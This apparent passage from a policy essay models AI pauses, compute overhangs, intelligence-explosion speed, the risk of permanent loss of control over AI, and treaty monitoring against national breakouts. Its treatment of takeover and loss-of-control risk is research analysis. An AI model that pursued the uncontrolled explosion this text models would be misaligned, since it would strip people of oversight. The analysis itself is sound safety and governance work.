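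Delays in sending new weights can still leave the model learning from attempts by an outdated version of itself, which works less well, as *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out. They can also leave chips idle. *TensorHub* (2026) split the training of a small model between two data centres. With an older transfer method, the second centre's chips waited 7.8 seconds for new weights in every 68-second step. A better method cut the step to 60 seconds. After a halt, a developer could therefore keep many chips in the data centres where they had been serving customers and use them for reinforcement learning.

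### Limits on the size and length of a run

However much power a developer has, it can't divide a run among an unlimited number of chips. The layers of a neural network do their calculations one after another, and each update normally has to wait for the one before. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how large a three-month run could be under these conditions. They put the delay for one calculation and the exchange of its results at about nine millionths of a second. The absolute limit then follows

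largest run ∝ (batch size × run length ÷ (number of layers × delay))²

With batches of 4 million tokens and 100 layers, the limit is about 2 × 10^31 operations. Efficiency starts to fall much sooner, at about 2 × 10^28, because H100s on standard networks can't move data fast enough.

These figures depend heavily on the batch size. Beyond a certain point, adding more text to a batch barely improves the update, so the extra compute is wasted. If the useful batch size grows quickly as models get larger, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's efficiency threshold rises to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. In its plan for a 10 GW run, Epoch AI cites research from 2025 to justify batches 275 times as large as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's 4 million tokens. This goes far beyond tested practice, since the largest batches for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had 63 million tokens. Even the lower threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP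 is about 40 times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known in 2025, so data movement probably wouldn't prevent a tenfold jump.

Hardware failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out, are a more immediate problem. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs spent at least 95 percent of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, the share fell to 44 percent, because something failed every 18 minutes and restarting the whole job took 10 minutes. Meta then changed the system so that when one group of GPUs failed, the others kept training while it restarted. This cut the lost time to 3 minutes per failure and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80 percent.

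At the same failure rate, a run on 400,000 GPUs would have a failure every four and a half minutes. Meta's old method would make no progress, because each restart would take longer than that. The new method would lose two-thirds of its time if it still lost 3 minutes to each failure. Linking groups of chips more loosely could solve this. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Ordinary training used 27 percent of the cluster's time productively, or 58 percent if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Eight loosely linked groups raised the figure to 88 percent.

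Some faults corrupt a run's results without stopping it. On the 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from faulty arithmetic to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

A developer with too few chips could run them for longer, but this stops paying after a while. Suppose that a run must finish at time T, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run that starts at time s with the best chips and methods of that date ends up with effective compute proportional to

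(T − s) × e^(gs)

This is greatest when the run lasts 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 per year, so the best run length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be 5.7 months. If they improved 36-fold a year, as they might after a research ban, it would be about three months, because a developer that waited a little would get much better methods.

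### A practitioner's doubts about very large runs

Lockwood (2026) argues in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that the largest training runs have been very hard to carry out and have not always been worthwhile. Lockwood supported one such run at Microsoft. These runs used some of the first GPUs off the production line, along with new processors and network equipment. Rare faults appeared only at full scale, with error messages no one had seen before. Specialists had to watch the runs day and night for weeks or months, and Lockwood knows few people who would do it again. *SIGMA* (2025) also reports frequent disruptions when developers train on newly introduced chips.

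New hardware might cause less trouble after a cap, since companies would already have used the chips to serve customers for months or years. It would cause more trouble after a halt in which companies had stored new machines unused.

Lockwood's main example is a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, evidently GPT-4.5. Two months later OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model, and it shut it down in July. The model cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and Lockwood estimates that each copy needed about 120 GPUs. Meanwhile, OpenAI's first reasoning model succeeded, though the company had probably trained it on an older, smaller supercomputer.

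Lockwood concludes that AI no longer needs ever larger supercomputers and that companies are still building them mostly because of past commitments. Lockwood admits that this is partly guesswork, and one disappointing model doesn't show that a run of the same size with better methods would fail. But Kaplan reports that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, which fits the argument. After a restart, many developers might use their extra chips for research and reinforcement learning before trying a record-breaking training run.

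Extra chips can also shorten a run. A model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. Based on data from about two dozen commercial runs, Lockwood suggests that developers now prefer runs of hours or days, partly because they find out sooner if something has gone wrong.

### A fleet ten times larger

To see how these limits combine, suppose a developer has the equivalent of 1 million H100s when a cap begins, close to the average for the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Its fleet triples every year, reaching 10 million when the cap ends 25 months later. Before the cap, its largest run used a tenth of the fleet for three months. Two such runs a year would use 5 percent of the fleet's yearly capacity. If half of the fleet is used for research, that is 10 percent of research compute, close to what Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI.

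An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. If training achieves 30 percent of that, the old run used 2.3 × 10^26 operations. The table shows what the developer could do in three months with different shares of the new fleet.

| Share of the fleet in one run | H100 equivalents | Operations in three months | Where the chips could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 million | 2.3 × 10^27 | One site the size of Colossus 2 |
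| 30 percent | 3 million | 7 × 10^27 | One of the largest sites due by 2028, or several of today's |
| 100 percent | 10 million | 2.3 × 10^28 | Many sites, with about 10 GW in total |

Only the last run would reach the point where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect efficiency to fall, and that run would leave no chips for customers or experiments. Without the cap, frontier training compute would have followed the old trend and grown about 29-fold in 25 months. The developer would need about 30 percent of its fleet to match that level.

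The leading companies would reach the limits of a single site sooner. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, or very roughly 5 million H100 equivalents. If either company's fleet then grew tenfold, a tenth of it would be larger than any single site due by early 2028.

Now suppose the developer in the example uses 10 percent of its fleet, or a million H100 equivalents, and can either jump straight to a run ten times as large as its last one or build up to it through smaller runs. Assume the data is ready, and the developer needs two months to free and test the chips, one month after each intermediate run to study the results, and two months at the end for testing and release. The smaller runs finish faster because they use the same chips.

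| Route | Run sizes, relative to the last run before the cap | Months of training | Months from end of cap to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jump | 10 | 3.0 | 7 |
| Two intermediate runs | 2.2, 4.6, 10 | 5.0 | 11 |
| Three intermediate runs | 1.8, 3.2, 5.6, 10 | 6.2 | 13 |

The direct jump is fastest if it works the first time. If the run fails after two months and engineers need another month to find out why, the release slips to month 10, and a second such failure delays it to month 13. On average, the direct jump would still be faster than two intermediate runs unless slightly more than half of all attempts failed in this way. The comparison slightly favours the intermediate runs because it assumes none of them fail.

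Money is a stronger reason to go in stages. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, two months of a failed run would waste about $4 billion. The two intermediate runs together would cost about the same, but each would produce a model the developer could sell, the first about five months after the cap ended. A developer with no close rival would probably build up gradually, while one that feared losing its lead might risk skipping the intermediate runs.

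If the developer first had to install a training network, the direct jump would take about ten months. The staged route might lose less time, because the smaller runs could start on the first chips ready.

All three routes are faster than the old trend, on which the largest runs took about 17 months to grow tenfold. But the cap lasted 25 months. A direct jump would produce the tenfold model 32 months after the cap began, and three intermediate runs would produce it after 38 months, compared with 17 on the old trend. That is a delay of 15 to 21 months, not counting any better algorithms that researchers found under the cap.

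### Research compute can return sooner

After a halt to all research, total research compute could jump long before the developer finished a larger training run. Experiments are mostly separate jobs, so they can run at different sites on chips of different ages, and a fault in one doesn't stop the others. If the developer in the example gave half of its 10 million H100 equivalents back to research, it would have ten times as much research compute as before the halt. With a research elasticity of one half, as in Gan's model, research would go about 3.2 times as fast as it did just before the halt. Under a cap on single runs, research compute wouldn't jump like this because it would have grown all along.

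The extra compute wouldn't all be useful at once. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Researchers or AI agents would also have to design enough worthwhile experiments to fill ten times as many chips. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but after a worldwide halt there would be no leader with newer methods to copy.

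The first improvements after a research halt would probably come from more reinforcement learning on existing models, perhaps within a few months. Much larger models would follow half a year to a year after the restart if the sites and power were ready.

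## Whether catch-up makes progress more abrupt and more dangerous

Some opponents of pauses believe a pause would do more harm than good because a burst of progress would follow it. Whether they are right depends on how much faster that progress would be and how much people learn during the pause.

### The case for building sooner

Sam Altman made the best-known version of the argument in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Takeoff is the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early AGI and a slow takeoff would be the safest combination. One reason was that an early AGI would arrive with less of a compute overhang, meaning it would have fewer chips available to speed up its own improvement (passage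 reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*).

Opponents of a pause also worry about losing feedback. Developers learn how a model misbehaves by building, testing and correcting it, and OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on existing models. Afterwards, they might face several generations' worth of improvement at once, without trusted models nearly as capable as the new ones to help check them. Before large language models, safety research was mostly theory and small experiments, and a long pause might push it back in that direction.

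The feedback argument was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study. They now have much more capable systems, and Gan cites Amodei's view that these make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. But a burst of progress is still a concern. Gan notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and that the AI Futures Project warns of a very fast takeoff if an international agreement ended with a lot of compute unused.

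### Altman's argument after the build-out

OpenAI has since helped create the abundance of compute that Altman argued would be dangerous. According to Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030*, the company's compute grew from about 0.2 GW in 2023 to an estimated 1.9 GW in 2025. The 2030 target of 30 GW is about 150 times the 2023 figure, and computing capacity would grow by even more because newer chips are more efficient.

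The logic of the argument still holds, since an AGI built this year would have less compute than one built in 2030. But developers are trying to get AGI sooner by buying more chips, which increases the compute available when it arrives. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, whereas falling chip prices alone would take almost three years to triple the compute a developer could buy on a flat budget. If a build-out brings AGI forward by two years but packs three years' worth of that price-driven growth into each remaining year, the takeoff could easily be faster than it would have been without the build-out.

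The new chips add to the danger even while they are serving customers, because the speed of a takeoff depends on all the chips that owners could move to research. A defender could fairly object only to calling them an "overhang", since they are already in use.

Altman's 2023 essay suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and might need to slow down together at critical moments. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have since proposed an international organisation that could coordinate such a slowdown. They also expect AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. If they are right, the amount of compute available to those systems matters more than it did in 2023.

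### Weighing the rebound against the time gained

The main effect of a pause is delay, and the rebound is a side effect. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post from August 2023, argues that people should not assume a side effect outweighs the main effect without working through the details. It also distinguishes two claims that opponents of pauses often conflate, that an overhang makes a pause less useful than it looks and that an overhang makes a pause harmful on balance.

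Like AI Impacts, the post compares steady progress through ten steps with a pause followed by all ten steps at once. Preferring steady progress assumes that developers would recover all ten steps that quickly, that researchers know which step is the dangerous one, and that what they learn from weaker models carries over to dangerous ones, since otherwise studying each step in turn is of little use.

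Catch-up would also have to be fast for a pause to substantially reduce the time researchers have with powerful models. If the dangerous stretch would take two years without a pause, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The post argues that this is unlikely, because much of the work has to happen in a fixed order.

As a rough check, in Gan's model the lab at full speed needs 15.1 months to cover the lower half of the capability scale and 2.9 months to cover the upper half. After a 12-month pause at the start, the upper half takes 2.1 months, so researchers lose about 25 days with the most powerful models but gain about six months with weaker ones, counting the pause itself. They would be worse off only if a month with the later models were worth more than seven months with the earlier ones. After a two-year pause, the upper half would take 1.4 months,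 less than half the original time.

Such an exchange rate isn't absurd, and someone who thinks the worst problems appear only in the strongest models might put it higher than seven. But it's unclear how much anyone could learn in 2.9 months, since the schedule would leave very little time even without a pause.

One commenter on the post replied that a large jump is risky even if safety researchers learn nothing special from powerful models, because schools, employers and governments also need time to adjust. OpenAI gave the same reason for preferring a gradual transition. Another commenter pointed out that stopping large training runs could change what kind of AI comes next. Researchers might turn to designs that are harder to understand than today's language models, or they might build better systems around existing models, whose written reasoning people can at least read. A pause could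 therefore make later progress more or less dangerous without changing its speed.

### How much faster an intelligence explosion could be

The most alarming estimates concern Plan A, under which countries would stop most software progress around 2030, just before AI systems could drive an intelligence explosion, but keep adding chips. In Forethought's critique of the plan, Davidson calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". Compute would grow roughly fivefold a year until 2033, or about 100-fold in total, and then more slowly, by another 100-fold by 2040.

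Davidson then uses an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as in 2030, so one that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

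The calculation has the form

speed-up = (growth in compute)^ε

where ε is the research elasticity. A fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute implies an elasticity of about 0.70, higher than Gan's one half. The table repeats the calculation with several values. The lowest is the weight that compute had in an estimate for OpenAI, and the highest follows from the sixfold slowdown that the AI Futures Project's model gave for a tenfold cut in compute.

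| Research elasticity | Speed-up by 2033 (100× compute) | Length of a one-year explosion | Speed-up by 2040 (10,000× compute) | Length of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4.6× | 11 weeks | 22× | 17 days |
| 0.50 (Gan) | 10× | 5 weeks | 100× | 4 days |
| 0.70 (Davidson) | 25× | 2 weeks | 600× | 14 hours |
| 0.78 | 36× | 10 days | 1,300× | 7 hours |

Using Davidson's elasticity instead of Gan's makes a 2040 explosion six times faster. The choice matters much less for short pauses. If compute grew fivefold during a one-year halt, research would restart 2.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.5 and 3.1 times as fast with 0.70. People who disagree about the elasticity could therefore agree that a one-year pause is tolerable but reach opposite conclusions about a ten-year pause.

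### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the research elasticity for a period in which AI systems do most of the research. The nearest evidence is on how well researchers and compute can replace each other, which Whitfill and Wu estimated in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour replaced each other easily. But when they accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute every year, extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that good data on research compute and wages were scarce.

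This disagreement affects the default speed of an explosion more than it affects the research elasticity. If AI systems do all the research, doubling the chips doubles both the number of AI researchers and the compute for their experiments, so it no longer matters whether one can replace the other. Research speed still wouldn't quite double, because researchers working in parallel repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this loss with an exponent. If the exponent is below 1, doubling research output less than doubles the rate of progress. With full automation, that exponent would be roughly the research elasticity.

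The elasticity should be lower while people are still needed for some tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI agents might help with only parts of the research process, in which case adding compute without adding people has diminishing returns. Gan's scenario starts when AI has automated software engineering but not all of research, so an elasticity below Davidson's is reasonable for its early months.

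The AI Futures Project's model tends to give high elasticities. In *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute, and the 80 percent interval for the slowdown corresponds to elasticities from 0.54 to 0.90. But this interval comes from the model's assumptions, not from observing a lab that lost its chips.

Past progress can't easily settle the matter either. Software and compute improved together, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on growing compute, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains. The paper also lists ways around a shortage of compute, such as predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI researchers became good at this, extra chips would matter less.

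The 2040 figures are more doubtful than the 2033 ones because they apply the same elasticity across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, far beyond anything a lab has experienced. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought, with great uncertainty, that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. They also thought that the time experiments take to run would hold it back. An explosion lasting 14 hours would be shorter than many training runs today, so most of its progress would have to come from changes that AI systems can test in minutes.

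Even on the slower figures, people would have very little time to react. With an elasticity of one half, an explosion that would otherwise take a year would still take only about five weeks in 2033, less time than most governments need to pass a law.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Faster progress isn't always more dangerous, because it also means spending less time with each dangerous system. Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it adds up month by month, like the danger of standing under an unstable cliff. Step hazard, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls transition risk according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It is like the danger of crossing a minefield,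 where running doesn't reduce the number of mines.

Gan combines the two in one equation for the monthly danger of losing control of AI for good:

danger per month = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard at capability F, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. H is the monthly danger summed over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Without safety knowledge, slower progress increases the state part of H because the lab spends more months at each capability level, but it doesn't change the step part.

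A pause in which nobody learns anything therefore adds to total risk while the lab waits, because people are still exposed to the state hazard of its current model. But after the restart, the lab crosses the later levels faster, so people spend less time exposed to the more dangerous models.

In Gan's scenario, which is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, H, during the pause and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, so the probability falls by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything. The other rows of the table come from the same equation.

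| 12-month pause starts at | Added while waiting | Saved after restart | Change in probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | −4.7 points |
| Month 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | −4.9 points |
| Month 12 | 0.212 | 0.267 | −1.4 points |
| Month 15 | 0.616 | 0.246 | +7.7 points |

The amount of risk a pause removes changes little with its starting date, but the risk added by waiting rises steeply because the lab is holding a more dangerous model. The two effects cancel for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the overall risk. That date doesn't depend on the 75 percent probability at full speed. If that probability were 10 percent, a pause at month 0 would lower it by about 1.2 points, and the effects would still cancel in month 12.8.

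In this model, an overhang makes an early pause safer, contrary to the usual worry. The result relies on assumptions that are easy to doubt. One is that danger rises steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous per month, a pause would only add exposure, since the lab would still finish 5.2 months late. Another is that danger ends when the lab reaches top-expert AI, perhaps because an AI still under control can help manage its successors. If the strongest model stayed dangerous, moving quickly towards it would reduce the total danger much less.

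The third assumption matters most for the overhang argument. Gan's step hazard is proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, leaving the total unchanged. Gan acknowledges that catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally to speed. That seems plausible, since a lab in a hurry might skip tests or miss a warning it would have noticed at half the speed.

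If step hazard rises with the square of speed, doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger and doubles the total danger for the same gain in capability. With the danger at full speed without a pause kept the same as before, the month-0 pause then raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause has no net effect if step hazard rises with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. Nobody knows the true exponent, so we can't tell from the model whether a wasted pause would be slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

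### How learning changes the balance

Few people propose a pause that would also stop safety research. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, so twelve extra months would remove about 64 percent. Catch-up reduces this benefit because a lab that progresses faster after the pause leaves less time for safety research before the final milestone. The lab reaches that milestone only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause, and 5.2 extra months of safety research would remove about 36 percent of the danger.

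Gan chose the 8.3 percent figure to reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess that a good safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. But the pause could still be worthwhile if research were much less productive than this. Even if step hazard rises with the square of speed, removing about 1.4 percent of later danger a month would cancel the harm from catch-up after a 12-month pause at the start.

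A longer halt with fast-growing compute is harder to defend in this way. The speed-up keeps growing as long as chips accumulate, while safety researchers may run out of useful things to try on the same models. Their work would then have to protect against a much faster explosion, involving models they had never seen. Plan A is meant to avoid this by letting models keep growing through added compute, which would give researchers stronger systems to study.

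### Which interruptions carry the risk

Catch-up is most worrying after a long research halt that ends overnight, if compute kept growing during the halt, because research could restart at several times its old speed. Research speed wouldn't jump like this after a cap on single training runs, and developers' smaller models would give some warning about the first much larger one.

A crash or a chip shortage is less likely to produce a burst, because fewer chips would accumulate, though either could end with a rush if a government provided emergency money.

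The way a restriction ends matters as much as the size of the overhang. Regulators who lifted a restriction deliberately could release the extra compute to research in stages. They could not do this if the pause collapsed because one party had secretly resumed frontier development, the case that worries Davidson most.

How much an overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Forethought argues that it matters little to someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, since making the explosion 100 times faster can't make things much worse. It matters much more to someone who puts the risk at only 10 percent because they think a lack of compute would prevent any software-driven explosion. Stockpiling chips could then allow an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

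Forethought used a comparison with manufacturing to estimate that, with a fixed stock of chips, software progress could reach at most about six times its 2025 speed. In such a model the ceiling is proportional to compute, so 100 times as many chips would raise it to about 600 times the 2025 speed.

However, Davidson's point about pessimists applies only to those who think catastrophe is almost certain. Suppose a faster explosion doubles H, the total danger. A 99 percent probability of catastrophe rises to 99.99 percent, and a 10 percent probability rises to 19 percent. But a 75 percent probability, the figure in Gan's scenario, rises to about 94 percent, the largest increase of the three. Someone who thinks disaster is likely but avoidable therefore has more reason to fear a pause that ends badly, and more reason to want one that ends well, than someone who thinks disaster is almost certain.

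## Why the temptation to break a pause grows with time

Suppose two countries agree to halt research into more capable AI but keep installing chips. If one of them secretly resumes frontier development (a breakout), it starts from the same capability whenever it cheats, but it has more chips if it cheats later. It would therefore take less time to reach its rival's level if it broke out in the third year of the pause than in the first. The response window, which is the time the rival has to notice and act before it loses its position, shrinks during the pause even though neither country's AI has improved.

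Gan quantifies how the temptation to break a pause grows with time in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The problem is specific to pauses imposed by laws and agreements, since a pause caused by a market crash has no rules to break.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

Gan's model has a leader and a follower, with numbers based on the United States and China. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. Other estimates of the lead are similar. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the general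 lead at six to nine months.

Closing a six-month gap takes 12 months because the follower has two sources of progress, and one of them dries up. It does its own research, and it also benefits from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. For example, Lawfare recalls that Google published the Transformer design in 2017 and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. The less the leader is ahead, the less there is to copy. In the simplest version of the model,

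follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Before the halt, the follower keeps pace with the leader, so its lag in months is the starting gap, G₀, divided by the follower's speed:

lag = G₀ / (a + δ × G₀)

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, which itself falls as the gap closes. Solving that equation gives the catch-up time:

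catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing the second result by the first gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Without diffusion, this ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio is 2 when u is about 3.9, meaning diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress.

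Suppose a follower is six months and 100 points behind. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. This falls to 10 points a month when it has closed half the gap, and to little more than 3.4 near the end.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and AI systems improve. In that version, diffusion initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share; Gan infers it from the two estimates by Lifland and colleagues, and it is sensitive to them. With the same catch-up time, the simple version would give 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

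### How the window shrinks

Compute and research speed grow as in Gan's model of a single lab, so the follower's own research would go twice as fast after a year of pausing and four times as fast after two. Diffusion doesn't speed up, because the gap stays the same. The catch-up time therefore falls by less than half each year, from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

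A fixed standard for inspections would therefore fail. Negotiators might require inspectors to detect a breakout within a year, which would be just enough at the start. If the follower broke out in month 12 and inspectors detected it ten months later, the inspectors would have met the standard, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

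A country will comply only if it expects cheating to turn out worse. To find when this holds, Gan gives each outcome a payoff in arbitrary units. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of the most powerful AI is worth another 4. If both pause or both develop AI, they share control equally. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

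| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does.

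With monitoring, a rival that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own programme, and both countries end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 by waiting. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is discovered in time and 3.2 if it is not. On average, this is no better than the 2.5 it gets from complying if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent.

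The monitoring needed for this depends on the length of the window. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they miss it throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A 32 percent chance of discovery requires m × w to be at least 0.383. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which means inspectors would have to find a breakout within 31 months on average. For a 6-month window, they would have to find it within about 16 months on average.

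Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, which is what it gains by pausing instead of racing. Gan sets the price so that 1.5 buys a monitoring rate of 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a critical window of about 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, adequate monitoring costs each country more than it gains by pausing.

The table shows how the follower's temptation to break the pause changes over time. Its third and fourth columns apply Gan's formula to a treaty whose monitoring never increases.

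| Month of pause | Catch-up time (months) | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Expected payoff from breaking out | Monitoring rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 68% | 2.50 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 72% | 2.59 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 76% | 2.67 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 80% | 2.75 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 83% | 2.83 | 0.067 |

Complying is always worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, so if monitoring stays fixed, the follower has a reason to cheat from the first month. If the countries keep increasing their monitoring, the agreement can last until month 18.9. By month 24, they could still deter a breakout, but the cost of inspections would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race.

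### What makes an agreement last longer or shorter

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

The 31.8-month limit comes from the example's 36-month pause. If a breakout began after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the breakout could succeed.

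Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. An agreement that made the follower learn as fast as the leader would cut the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

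Countries that are more alike have less time. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and the agreement can start only if monitoring gets cheaper. If the two countries are also level in capability, either one is ahead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement between them can work only if a small lead isn't worth much. If a country has to gain the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress before its lead is decisive, the agreement can hold until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it can't start.

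### How far to trust the dates

The direction of these results is more reliable than the dates. Catch-up time must fall if compute grows while capability stands still. But Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and other values give very different dates.

The catastrophe probabilities in the game are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With the simulation's figures, the leader's threat to restart is not credible at first, because joining a cheating follower would make catastrophe so much more likely that the leader prefers to let the follower go ahead alone. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If a race leads to catastrophe only 28 percent of the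 time, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

In this model, deterring a breakout is also very different from being able to stop one. A breakout in the first month would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and about half the time even if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for. Governments that saw a breakout as a threat to their survival would want a much lower success rate, and would have to value the agreement much more highly to pay for it.

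Perhaps the weakest assumption is that a temporary lead decides the contest. Suppose the follower breaks the pause on the first day and the leader stays paused for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability. When the leader restarts, it has eight times its original research capacity. It goes from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI in 3.6 months instead of 18 and finishes first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can do something decisive while it is ahead, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

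Even when an agreement can hold, the model does not guarantee that it will. A country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too, so a race remains a stable outcome. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. A false alarm could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What unequal compute does to the incentives

The United States has far more AI compute than China. A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) shows the United States with 77 percent of the total and China with 12 percent, or about six to one. Freedom Frequency puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at about nine to one.

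Parrack argues that this advantage lets the US slow down, even alone. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which at equal capability would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so it matches Gan's research elasticity of one half. The US could therefore give up part of its lead, then match China's speed with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the two countries' models became equally good, the US could still run about nine times as many copies.

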